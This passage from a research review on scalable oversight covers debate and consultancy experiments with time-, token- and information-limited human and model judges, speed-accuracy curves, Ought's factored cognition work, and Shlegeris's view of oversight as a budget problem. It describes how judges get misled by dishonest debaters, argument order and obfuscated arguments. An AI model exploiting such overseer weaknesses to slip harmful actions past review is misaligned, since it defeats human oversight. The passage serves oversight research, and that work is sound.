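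Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task. Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is a weak baseline, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. They also compared debate with direct answering, in which the judge saw only the question and the two options.

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, text hidden | Debate against direct answering, text-only questions with nothing hidden |
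|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate. They also think Gemini Pro 1.5's results provide little evidence about oversight when it judges equally capable models and no information is hidden from it. They rely most on the other two judges, whose results suggest that debate helps slightly or not at all when no information is hidden from the judge. Only one significant gain remains, and its p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence in a study that made so many comparisons.

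Every judge did better when it could read the hidden text than when it saw a debate about it, including Gemma 7B, which was much weaker than the debaters. Debate therefore recovered only part of the accuracy lost to truncation. However, the supervisors these experiments represent may not have the option of reading the text.

The team also read 24 debates in which Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest judge, chose the wrong answer. On the logic puzzles, the judge's faulty logic caused 11 of the 12 mistakes, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. On TruthfulQA, six of the 12 questions were ambiguous, and only one mistake came from a lack of outside information. In the human debates about hidden stories, judges most often made mistakes because the honest debater used the evidence poorly. More evidence would have helped those judges, but not a judge that failed to use a decisive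 point already made in the debate.

In a further test, the consultant could choose which answer to defend. It chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions. Judges tended to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. When one of two debaters made the choice instead, judges did slightly worse if that debater was right and much better if it was wrong. Overall accuracy on the hidden-text tasks was still higher with consultancy than with debate, because judges who agree with a consultant that is right 88% of the time will usually be right. Judges can therefore score well on overall accuracy by deferring to a capable model, so researchers also need to check the false positive rate.

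### Limits on a judge's reasoning

A model that answers without written reasoning is the closest equivalent to a hurried person. If haste hurts its accuracy, letting it reason first should help. Kenton and colleagues let their judges reason before answering and found that this either made no significant difference or reduced accuracy. They suspect that weak judges followed their own reasoning over better arguments from the debaters. Neither cutting debates from three rounds to one nor giving judges six worked examples had a significant effect. These judges predate models trained to reason at length, so the result may not hold for newer models.

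A finer way to limit a model is to cap the number of tokens it may write. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, doubled the cap from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens on Taiwanese exam questions about accounting and audit law. Accuracy rose by 0.21 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.6 points, and the run took 1.72 times as long. The model answered the questions itself rather than judging answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about judges.

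The experiment shows how a token cap differs from a timer. With the smaller cap, 15.9% of responses contained no readable answer, and doubling the cap reduced this only to 14.0%. With the larger cap, 130 questions gained a readable answer, but 103 others lost one. Only 8% of the responses that hit the cap were stuck repeating themselves. More often, the model went back and forth between readings of a statute without settling on one.

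When time ran out in the 45-second maths experiment, the judges had to guess, and a guess between two options is right half the time. A model that reaches its token cap before answering is marked wrong. To imitate a deadline with a token cap, an experimenter must therefore make the model answer when it reaches the cap. Otherwise the model's accuracy will mostly reflect how many of its responses were unfinished.

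Extra reasoning also helps little when a model lacks the relevant facts. On questions about everyday life in Taiwan, Huang and colleagues found that the reasoning version of a small model scored 39.0% and the ordinary version 40.9%. They conclude that longer thinking cannot recover facts the model never learned.

Model judges often score the same answer differently on different attempts, so researchers can also use more computation to ask the judge the same question several times. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) presents a method for dividing a fixed number of queries among answers, with more going to those whose scores vary most. The method matched the worst-case error of the closest practical alternatives with almost half as many queries. Averaging repeated scores reduces random variation, but it cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

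### People and models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues showed debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to people and to eight model judges. The debaters had no hidden text and relied on the model's existing knowledge of topics such as nuclear fusion and exoplanets.

The researchers recruited lay people through Prolific and told them not to consult the internet, chatbots or books. They did not hurry the judges, and they excluded anyone who finished unusually quickly or failed an attention check. They kept 507 of about 690 participants across five experiments.

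Each person first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that people have or have not developed supersonic aircraft. This sorted judges by whether their belief about the topic was correct. The judge then chose between two more specific statements and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. After a three-round debate or consultancy, with arguments limited to 100 words per turn, the judge chose again. In a third version, the final question was about a related fact that the debate had not covered.

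| Help | Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related fact | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The improvement in the main debate condition was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer switched away from it. Consultants moved people almost equally in both directions: 16 of the 39 who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, and 18 of the 41 who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one. Yet average confidence rose more after a consultancy (from 57 to 73) than after a debate (from 58 to 68).

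The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. Its final score was nine points higher, a difference that could easily be chance with groups of this size. The stronger evidence is that the same people improved, and that those who changed their minds mostly moved towards the truth.

The model judges saw each debate twice, once with the argument for the true statement first and once with it second. These are their scores when the researchers gave them no special instructions about what to believe:

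| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters (2024) | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters (2024) | 68.2% | 58.6% |

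Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. All eight models were more accurate before the debate than the people were after it, so they needed much less help. Carro and colleagues think the relevant facts were probably in the models' training data.

To lower the starting score, they gave the judges a handicap that people did not need. A system prompt (standing instructions to the model) assigned each judge either the true or the false general belief. With the false belief, most models started far below chance, and debate corrected few of them:

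| Judge with a mistaken belief | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |

The increase for people was large, but with only 45 people it was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The model results are also hard to interpret. Unlike a person who wrongly thinks that nobody has built a quantum computer, the model was told to respond authentically from its assigned perspective. It was also told to change its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues concede that these instructions may conflict, so the scores may partly reflect which instruction the model followed.

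The researchers also tried directly changing the internal activity of the three small models, to push it towards characters such as someone afraid of flying. Debate did not significantly improve any of these models, with or without these changes.

The order of the arguments affected some small models much more than the debate itself did. After the debate, Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma scored 67.7% and 27.3%. Llama scored 74.4% before the debate, so the same debates would have seemed to help or harm it depending on the order. The order had no significant effect on Claude Sonnet 4.

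Kenton and colleagues found that model judges favoured answers in one position, more so in debates than when answering directly. They recommend randomly placing the right answer first or second, which keeps this bias from skewing average accuracy but does not make the judge better at weighing the arguments.

### Models in place of limited people

Carro and colleagues called their model judges weaker because the debater scored higher on general benchmarks. On the study's questions, however, even the smallest models knew more than the people they might replace. Before any help, average accuracy was 48.5% for people and 79.6% for models without an assigned belief. Some models were instead weak in consistency, as their verdicts changed with the order of the arguments. A general benchmark score does not show whether a judge lacks knowledge or consistency.

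Model judges resemble people most closely when a text is hidden from the judge. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, both people and a model judge were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, though by 10 points for people and 22 for the model. Without a hidden text, Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with debate than with consultancy. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. If that is right, a model can stand in for a person who has not seen a document, but is a poor substitute for a person who does not know the subject.

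Training may be another reason for the difference. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers mostly train and test chat models on direct questions, so judging a debate is unfamiliar to the models. They suggest training models specifically as judges, which might remove a weakness unrelated to the ones researchers want to imitate. They also suspect that models favour text from their own model family, since the Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than one would expect from its general ability.

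Models also behave differently from people in groups. In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, the majority answer of three people who read the same debate was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. For three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, two assigned one belief and the third assigned the other, the majority's accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 53.8%, and panels of seven copies did little better. Discussion among the copies did not help, and the copy holding the minority view was about three times as likely to change its answer as the others. Discussion did raise accuracy, from 58.3% to 64.3%, in panels of seven that mixed different models and assigned characters.

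Experimenters can at least check whether a model judge is paying attention to the task, as Pang and colleagues did for people with catch questions. Huang and colleagues at first required three model judges to approve each draft question about everyday life in Taiwan. Two of them approved 99% and 92% of the questions, so approval depended almost entirely on the third, which approved 36%. The team then tested ten candidate judges on questions with deliberate errors, such as a wrong answer marked as correct. Every competent candidate caught all the errors, and the only disagreements were about subjective points, such as whether a question was interesting.

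## How accuracy changes as a limit is loosened

Most of these experiments test only one value of their limit, so each gives one figure for how much the limit lowered accuracy. A dose-response curve plots judge accuracy against the size of the limit, such as the seconds allowed. It would run from a limit so tight that judges can only guess to no limit at all. It would show how much another minute improves accuracy and when more time stops helping. A second curve for assisted judges at the same limits would show at which of them the AI's help makes a difference.

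Few studies come close to measuring how accuracy changes as a limit is loosened. Irving and colleagues gave their small neural network judge either four or six pixels. Huang and colleagues compared two token caps, but their model answered questions instead of judging. The closest test with people judging arguments under a timer is a pilot that Parrish and colleagues ran for their one-turn debate experiment.

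### Sixty, 90 and 120 seconds

The pilot judges were a separate group from the 194 workers in the main experiment. Parrish and colleagues recruited them on Mechanical Turk through two qualifying stages. Fifty-five took part, and five judged each question. The pilot ran in three rounds while the writers were still producing arguments, because the judges' decisions set the writers' bonuses. Everyone had 60 seconds in the first round. In the second, the team raised the limit to 90 seconds for half of the questions. In the third, half of the questions had a limit of 90 seconds and half had 120.

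The researchers describe the result differently in the main text and an appendix. In the main text, they say that limits between 60 and 120 seconds made virtually no difference, and that people were slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90. In the appendix, they say that accuracy rose with longer limits, most of all for judges who had only the passage. They plot the scores but don't give the numbers. Both descriptions could be true if judges with only the passage gained a little while those with snippets or arguments lost a little. That would make sense, since a judge without snippets has to spend time finding the right part of the story.

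The design makes small effects hard to see. The team never used 60 and 120 seconds in the same round, and by the third round the judges had more practice and the writers knew which of their arguments had won. Practice alone can raise accuracy a good deal. In the main experiment, judges gained about four points between their first ten tasks and their last ten. Pang and colleagues saw accuracy rise 19 points over six rounds with the timer fixed at 45 seconds, though some of that rise may have come about because they removed 11 workers for low accuracy on the untimed version of the task, mostly after the first or second round.

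Loosening a limit that most people don't reach will not change accuracy much. In the main experiment, even the median judge with only the passage answered after 69 of the 90 seconds. The pay encouraged judges to answer early. By the team's estimate, a judge who was right 65% of the time and spent 90 seconds on each task earned $16.40 an hour, or about 14 cents per half minute. If more tasks were waiting, another half minute on a question was worth it only if it raised the chance of winning the 40-cent bonus by at least about 34 percentage points.

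Parrish and colleagues found no link between a judge's average time and average accuracy, but this compares different people and does not show how the same person would do with more time. A slow judge may be careful or may be struggling, and the two effects would cancel out. They concede that 120 seconds may still have been too short, though they would then have expected the results to vary more between workers. At the pace Bowman and colleagues assumed for these stories, two minutes is enough to read 7% to 13% of the text, so the pilot covered only the very start of the curve relating time to accuracy.

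Extra time has helped on other kinds of question. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) studied whether algorithms could predict the judgements people reach after long thought. People made rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and judged politicians' claims. FHI, the Oxford institute that published the report, states that people gave better answers to both when they had more time for thinking and research. The extra time therefore gave them a chance to gather more facts as well as to think for longer.

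### Joining points from different studies

Since no single study supplies the curve for QuALITY, it is tempting to assemble one from several. Researchers have measured unassisted judges with the story on screen at 45 seconds, 90 seconds and five minutes. The raw scores are not comparable, because the 90-second judges chose between two options and the others between four. The usual correction for guessing is

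corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

where chance is one divided by the number of options. It comes from a simple model in which a judge knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. Accuracy is then k + (1 − k) × chance, and solving for k gives the formula.

| Judges | Time per question | Options | Accuracy | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
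| Pang and colleagues | 45 seconds | 4 | 48.2% | 31% |
| Parrish and colleagues, passage only | 90 seconds | 2 | 68.0% | 36% |
| Bowman and colleagues | 5 minutes | 4 | 48.6% | 31% |
| Pang and colleagues, vote of three readers | No limit | 4 | 93.5% | 91% |

If we treat the three timed rows as a single dose-response curve, accuracy rises between 45 and 90 seconds and is back at its starting level at five minutes. Differences between the studies must be obscuring the effect of time.

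One difference is in the questions. The 68.0% comes from questions whose wrong option had tempted both hurried and untimed workers. On the other two groups of questions in the same experiment, passage-only judges scored 62.5% and 70.2%, or 25% and 40% after correction. The corrected score therefore varies more across question groups than between any two of the timed studies.

The correction also assumes that judges guess evenly among the options, but QuALITY's writers earned bonuses for questions that prevented this. Suppose a judge can always rule out two of four options but cannot choose between the last two. The judge scores 50%, which the formula corrects to 33%. Parrish and colleagues in effect removed the easy options by keeping only one tempting wrong answer. On that two-option version, the same judge still scores 50%, but the corrected score is zero.

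The participants were also paid differently. The Mechanical Turk workers earned a bonus for each correct answer, while Bowman and colleagues paid their judges at least $20 an hour regardless of accuracy. Including the speed-reader they left out would raise the five-minute average to 56.7%, or 42% after correction. The three timed scores would then rise from 31% to 36% to 42%, so whether they look like a dose-response curve depends on one person.

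The correction does not change the gap recovered if the unassisted, assisted and reference scores come from questions with the same number of options. It subtracts a constant from all three scores and then divides them by a constant, and both constants cancel out.

### The speed-accuracy curve

Psychologists have long measured how accuracy grows with time on tasks much simpler than judging. In a typical experiment, a person sees something and has to answer within about 300 milliseconds of hearing a tone. The experimenter varies the delay before the tone. *Bayesian adaptive method for estimating speed–accuracy tradeoff functions of multiple task conditions* lists other ways to make people faster or slower, including instructions, payments and deadlines. A judge's timer is a deadline, so it sets only the latest time for an answer, whereas the tone sets when people answer and so lets the experimenter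 know how long each person took.

A slow answer can come from slow thinking or from a decision to be careful, and recording how long people choose to take does not show which. Johns, Matsuki and Van Dyke (2015), in *Poor readers' retrieval mechanism*, avoided this problem by controlling when people answered. They played recorded sentences that either made sense, such as "The book ripped", or did not, such as "The book laughed". Fifteen tones sounded 350 milliseconds apart, starting just before the last word, and listeners judged at each tone whether the sentence made sense. In the first experiment, five Yale undergraduates each heard 384 sentences, which allows up to 5,760 responses per person.

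Researchers usually fit such data with a curve that *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* credits to the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren:

A(t) = L × (1 − exp(−b × (t − d))) for t above d, and A(t) = 0 before that

Here t is the time before the answer and A(t) is accuracy above chance, so a person who is only guessing scores zero. Psychologists usually measure it as d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which compares how often people accept good items with how often they accept bad ones. Someone who accepts everything scores zero on this measure as well. *The structure-sensitivity of memory access* explains what the other three letters describe:

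- **d, the intercept,** is the moment when the person first does better than guessing. For someone searching a story, it would be roughly the time needed to find the first relevant sentence.
- **b, the rate,** is how quickly accuracy grows after that.
- **L, the asymptote,** is the level at which accuracy settles when more time no longer helps.

The time d + 1/b is a quick measure of speed because accuracy has reached about 63% of L by then, as *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction* notes. By d + 3/b, accuracy has reached 95% of L, so waiting longer adds little.

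In these terms, a time limit stops judges partway along their own curve, while a lack of ability lowers L. Suppose two judges are equally fast, with d = 30 seconds and 1/b = 120 seconds, but L is 90% for the first and 50% for the second. The first judge scores 50% after 127 seconds, and the second levels off at about 50% by ten minutes. Anyone who measured them only at those times would think them equally weak. If both had ten minutes, the difference would show, because the first would score 89%.

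Johns and colleagues found that poor readers were less accurate than skilled readers and slower to retrieve what they had heard. A weaker judge may therefore have a lower b as well as a lower L, so a slow rise in accuracy does not prove that lack of time was the only problem.

Some versions of the curve leave out L altogether. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* used six time windows between 0.7 and 4.2 seconds, with 60 trials in each, and fitted the proportion of correct answers with

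P(t) = c + (1 − c) × (1 − exp(−(t − d) / s))

where c is the chance of guessing correctly and s controls how steeply the curve rises. Subtracting c and dividing by 1 − c turns the left side into the guessing correction. What remains on the right levels off at 1, so the formula assumes that anyone with enough time will always be right. That may be reasonable for a quick judgement about dots on a screen. It would be badly wrong for GPQA's non-experts, who had the web and averaged more than half an hour per question but scored only 34%, or 12% after correction.

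Nobody has shown that the smooth curve fits the accuracy of a judge reading a story. The psychologists' tasks take a few seconds, while a judge with five minutes searches, reads, changes their mind and searches again. Accuracy on one question may jump when the judge finds the decisive passage. Average accuracy over many questions could still follow a smooth curve, but its shape would depend on where the decisive passages appear in the stories.

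The curve has three unknowns, so fitting it takes at least three time limits, and checking the fit takes more. The pilot's limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds are too close together to estimate L. The limits would have to range from under a minute to half an hour. By a standard rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in accuracy between two limits requires about 1,600 independent judgements at each. At the rates Parrish and colleagues paid, 1,600 judgements at 90 seconds cost about $700 before platform fees. At $20 an hour, 1,600 judgements at five minutes would cost about $2,700. Cost alone does not explain why the curve has not been measured, at least for the shorter limits.

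### How the limit changes the gap recovered

The missing curve matters because the gap recovered depends on where the experimenter sets the limit. The formula is easier to analyse in another form:

gap recovered = 1 − (reference − assisted) / (reference − unassisted)

The fraction is the share of the gap that remains after the help. In the five-minute reading experiment, the average assisted judge scored 76.8% against a reference of 93.5%, which leaves 16.7 points. If a looser limit raised unassisted accuracy and nothing else changed, those 16.7 points would make up a growing share of a shrinking gap:

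| Unassisted accuracy | Points added by the model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 48.6% (measured) | 28.2 | 63% |
| 56.7% (measured, with the speed-reader) | 20.1 | 55% |
| 60% | 16.8 | 50% |
| 70% | 6.8 | 29% |
| 75% | 1.8 | 10% |

The percentage of the gap recovered also becomes less stable as the gap closes. One more point of unassisted accuracy lowers it by about 0.8 percentage points when unassisted accuracy is near 48.6%, and by about three when it is near 70%. An experimenter can get a high percentage by choosing a tight limit, and a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell whether that happened.

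The table is only half of the calculation, because a looser limit would help assisted judges as well. To keep the gap recovered at 63% when unassisted accuracy is 70%, assisted accuracy would have to reach 84.8%. Whether it would is unknown, but the speed-accuracy curve suggests how the two might move together. Suppose that judges working alone take a long time to improve (d = 20 seconds, 1/b = 400 seconds). Judges with a chat assistant lose a minute to typing and reading before it helps them, then improve quickly (d = 60 seconds, 1/b = 120 seconds). Both groups level off at 90%, which is also the reference. These numbers are invented, and the scores exclude guessing:

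| Time limit | Alone | With the assistant | Points added | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8.6% | 0.0% | −8.6 | −11% |
| 2 minutes | 19.9% | 35.4% | 15.5 | 22% |
| 5 minutes | 45.3% | 77.8% | 32.5 | 73% |
| 10 minutes | 68.9% | 89.0% | 20.1 | 95% |
| 20 minutes | 85.3% | 90.0% | 4.7 | 100% |

The same assistant looks harmful at one minute and perfect at 20. The points it adds peak at around five minutes and then shrink to almost nothing, while the share of the gap to a perfect score that it recovers keeps rising. That share fell as the limit loosened when assisted accuracy was fixed, but it rises here, so the direction depends on how quickly the help works. The pixel experiment is a real case of a rise. When the liar could change its claim, debate recovered 22% of the gap with four pixels and 37% with six.

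A very tight time limit can make useful help look useless because judges have no time to use it. This may have happened with the arguments in the 90-second debate experiment. Measuring judges' accuracy with and without the arguments at several time limits would show whether judges needed more time to use them or the arguments were no help at all.

### More people or more minutes

Adding judges can also improve accuracy. Combining the votes of four unassisted judges raised accuracy from 57.2% to 66.0% on the exam questions, but only from 48.6% to 50.0% on the timed reading questions. Each reader had five minutes. One person given all 20 minutes could have read most or all of a story and would probably have done far better than the four together, though nobody ran that comparison. The exam judges had no timer, so extra time would have helped them less than other people's knowledge did.

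A group can also divide a job among its members, rather than have everyone do the same job and vote. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, spent about two years testing whether people can solve long problems by each working briefly on one part, an approach it calls factored cognition. In the last two months of 2018, Ought (2018) held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organisations. Most sessions used reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. Participants split a question into smaller ones, passed them on and used the answers that came back, usually with 90 seconds for each piece of work.

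When groups divided the work, a question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought thought they could solve many or all of them with more time in total. It also concluded that the 90-second limit did force people to divide the work, but that the frantic pace might make the problems harder than necessary. It became more optimistic about limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters, instead of limiting their time, a switch that researchers have rarely made.

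In a second set of experiments, programmers worked in relay on mathematical puzzles. Each had ten minutes, then left notes and code for the next person. Over 281 turns, or about 47 hours, they solved four of 40 puzzles. Some of the programmers could not have solved the puzzles alone with any amount of time. Ought did not know how accurate they would be with unlimited time (L in the speed-accuracy curve), so it could not tell how many failures came from the short shifts. The programmers did better when they used part of their turn to simplify the notes for the next person, though this left them less time for the puzzle.

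The following year, Ought moved from solving problems to judging answers, and limited information instead of time. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a judge who had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review gave different answers, one honest and one meant to mislead. Neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Each pair of replies went to a new judge under the same limit, who could ask further questions, until a judge was willing to decide without asking any more.

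Even without the timer, one album question led to 42 further questions and 195 pieces of work by 22 people, and it still had no answer after more than two months. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single line of questioning to follow and concede the rest. It also began giving the same piece of work to several people and taking a vote, because one judge's avoidable mistake could decide the question in favor of the misleading expert. Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

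In its last published experiment on this, Ought (2020) had judges check arguments that had been broken into trees of smaller claims. The depth of the tree is a rough measure of how much help the judges got. At depth zero, where the argument was not broken down, judges did no better than chance at telling true main claims from false ones. With the breakdown, they could distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones. Ought called its analysis exploratory and listed methodological limitations. Wei Dai, a reader commenting on Evans's (2020) *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, thought the results were not very conclusive and could find no later ones.

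## Whether the limits measure haste or missing ability

The main objection to time limits is that they rush the judge, whereas researchers are worried about judges who lack the ability to do the task. Most people could answer a QuALITY question correctly if they had an hour with the story. Nobody knows whether an hour, or even a year, would be enough for a person to check the work of an AI system far more capable than any human.

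Anything that saves time raises a hurried judge's score, whether it is an assistant that finds the right paragraph in a long story or a good index. Neither would do much for a judge who cannot follow a step in a physics argument, because that judge can already see the step. A method could therefore recover most of the gap in a five-minute reading experiment and none of it with a judge who cannot follow the argument, and researchers could not predict this from the first result.

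The objection combines two claims. The first is that a time limit makes judges hasty but not less able. For QuALITY this is true almost by construction, since the answer key came from ordinary readers who had no time limit. The second is that help for hasty judges would be useless to judges who lack ability. This is much harder to establish, because an assistant that explains an unfamiliar term, or a debater who points out a contradiction, might help both kinds of judge.

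Limits on information and tools are less open to the objection that they measure haste, because judges cannot work out a hidden story or an unknown fact by thinking longer. But one document or one search could give them what they lack, whereas GPQA's non-experts did badly even with web access.

### Oversight as a question of cost

The best reply to the objection comes from a post that does not mention laboratory time limits, Buck Shlegeris's *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), published on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. Shlegeris wrote that people usually explain the need for scalable oversight by imagining an extremely powerful AI whose actions are too subtle for humans to understand. He agreed that this is part of the problem, but he considered the more central case to be an AI that takes a great many actions, each of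 which humans would eventually understand if they could spend long enough on it.

Suppose a company has 50 reviewers who each work eight hours a day, or 1.44 million seconds in total. If its AI agents take 100,000 actions a day, the reviewers have about 14 seconds for each action. They could instead spend 24 minutes on each of 1,000 actions and leave the other 99,000 unchecked. Either way, a harmful action could get through even if humans were capable of understanding it.

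Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from early models that are powerful but not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a model would go undetected if the project spent its whole budget checking it, but very plausible that it would go undetected if the project spent only what it spends checking an ordinary action. He grants that this distinction disappears for actions so subtle that checking one would cost more than the entire project.

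If he is right, a timer is a fair model of the real difficulty, and help that only saves time is what judges need. Some judging already happens at this pace, as at the Los Angeles court. Wen and colleagues point out that companies train, test and advertise models using ratings that often come from untrained, anonymous users who may spend about a minute on each.

The reply works only if the experiment's time limit resembles a real budget, and none of the QuALITY experiments based its limit on such a budget. A timer on each question also prevents judges from deciding easy cases in seconds and using the time saved on hard ones, as a sensible reviewer would.

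Future budgets may not be small, either. Shlegeris thinks people neglect the possibility that larger models will learn more from each label (a reward or preference that the checking produces). The best way to train early powerful models might then be to use far fewer labels and spend far more on each, in which case a five-minute limit would be much too short. One commenter pointed him to a paper that found larger reinforcement-learning models learned more from the same amount of data, though in a set-up with several agents.

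Shlegeris also distinguished two ways in which checking can be too slow. With low throughput, judges cannot check enough actions for the money. With high latency, each verdict arrives too late, for example when an agent is waiting for permission to do something potentially catastrophic. Hiring more judges raises throughput, but it speeds up each verdict only if the judges can share the work, and Ought's groups found sharing the work very slow.

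Readers of the post asked what it means to understand an action. One could not see how anyone would understand a maze-solving AI's left turn separately from its plan for the whole maze. A reply gave the example of an AI that changes some code to add a feature. The reviewer has to rate the change and decide whether it introduces a vulnerability, and can look through the code, the tests and everything the AI did along the way. The claim then became narrower: the reviewer doesn't need to know the best solution to a problem, only enough to tell how good the AI's solution is.

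The maze example still shows that time-limit experiments can't represent every oversight problem. A QuALITY question has a self-contained answer, and a judge gets closer to it by spending more time with the story. But if the harm in an agent's plan lies in how the steps combine, spending more time on one step may reveal nothing.

Another commenter agreed with the argument about cost but linked to work on obfuscated arguments, which pose a further problem. The opposing debater may know that such an argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it among many plausible steps. Giving the judge another hour would not help much if the debater, who knows more, cannot say where to look.

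### What people do with AI advice under time pressure

Researchers who study how people use AI advice have tested time pressure more directly than oversight researchers have. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, 2023) asked people to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. Everything people needed was on the screen, so the puzzles required care but no prior knowledge. An AI recommended a medicine and gave a reason, and the researchers fixed its average score at 0.70.

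In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked through as many puzzles as they could in 20 minutes. Some saw two timers. One counted down the 20 minutes, and the other restarted at 60 seconds for each puzzle and turned red at zero, though people could keep working on the puzzle after that. The table shows three of the four versions of the task. The last column is the share of the AI's wrong or inferior recommendations that people followed.

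| AI recommendation | Score, without and with timers | Seconds per puzzle | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Shown at the start | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Shown after the person's own answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

An early recommendation raised scores by 11 points without timers and by 23 with them. The gain was larger with timers only because unassisted scores fell. People who received the recommendation scored slightly lower with timers than without, and copied many more of the AI's mistakes. The unassisted scores are the least certain in the table, because those groups were half the size of the others, but a tight limit in a judging experiment can exaggerate the value of help in the same way.

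The average also hides a difference between participants. Swaroop and colleagues split them into those who followed bad advice more often and those who followed it less often. Only the second group scored higher than both the AI and unassisted people, and it did so with or without timers. Participants' tendency to follow bad advice was stable from the first half of the session to the second. Dropping judges who agree too readily with the model, as Wen and colleagues did, therefore changes what an experiment can show about people in a hurry.

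Judges in a hurry also rely on cues unrelated to the AI's accuracy. In the 90-second debate experiment, Parrish and colleagues found that each additional quotation supporting an option made judges about four percentage points more likely to choose it when they also saw arguments. Ten extra words of argument added 1.2 points, although arguments for correct answers were no longer than those for wrong ones. The experiment had no untimed group, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the timer.

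Expertise does not remove the effect of time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate for the same images. Half of the images in each session had a time limit. Researchers can measure reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure). An expert who first estimated 30%, saw an AI estimate of 50% and settled on 40% would score 0.5.

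*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, a 2024 paper on what appears to be the same experiment, gives average reliance on the AI as 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. The experts' confidence hardly changed, at 3.65 and 3.63 on a five-point scale, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed the increase in reliance. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong AI one about 7% of the time, and that time pressure did not make this more frequent. But when it happened under time pressure, the final estimates were further from the truth. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

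Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time pressure increased reliance on AI advice and another in which it reduced reliance. Swaroop and colleagues report that Cao and colleagues separately varied the time people had to give a first answer and the time they had to reconsider it after seeing the AI's advice. Cutting the time before the first answer did not consistently increase reliance, and cutting the time to reconsider usually reduced it, perhaps because people stuck with their first answers. Most judging experiments use a single timer for both stages, which could increase or reduce judges' reliance.

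Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied both the time limit and when participants could use a chatbot. They asked 393 people to act as city councillors and write an essay on whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water contamination case. Participants had seven documents, including a leaked cost estimate and a campaign pamphlet, and either 10 or 30 minutes. In a pilot without a time limit, people took 20 minutes on average. The chatbot, built on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, could answer questions about all the documents.

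Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each assessment of a source's reliability, and lost points for inventions, repetition and writing errors. These are the average scores:

| When the chatbot was available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
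| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

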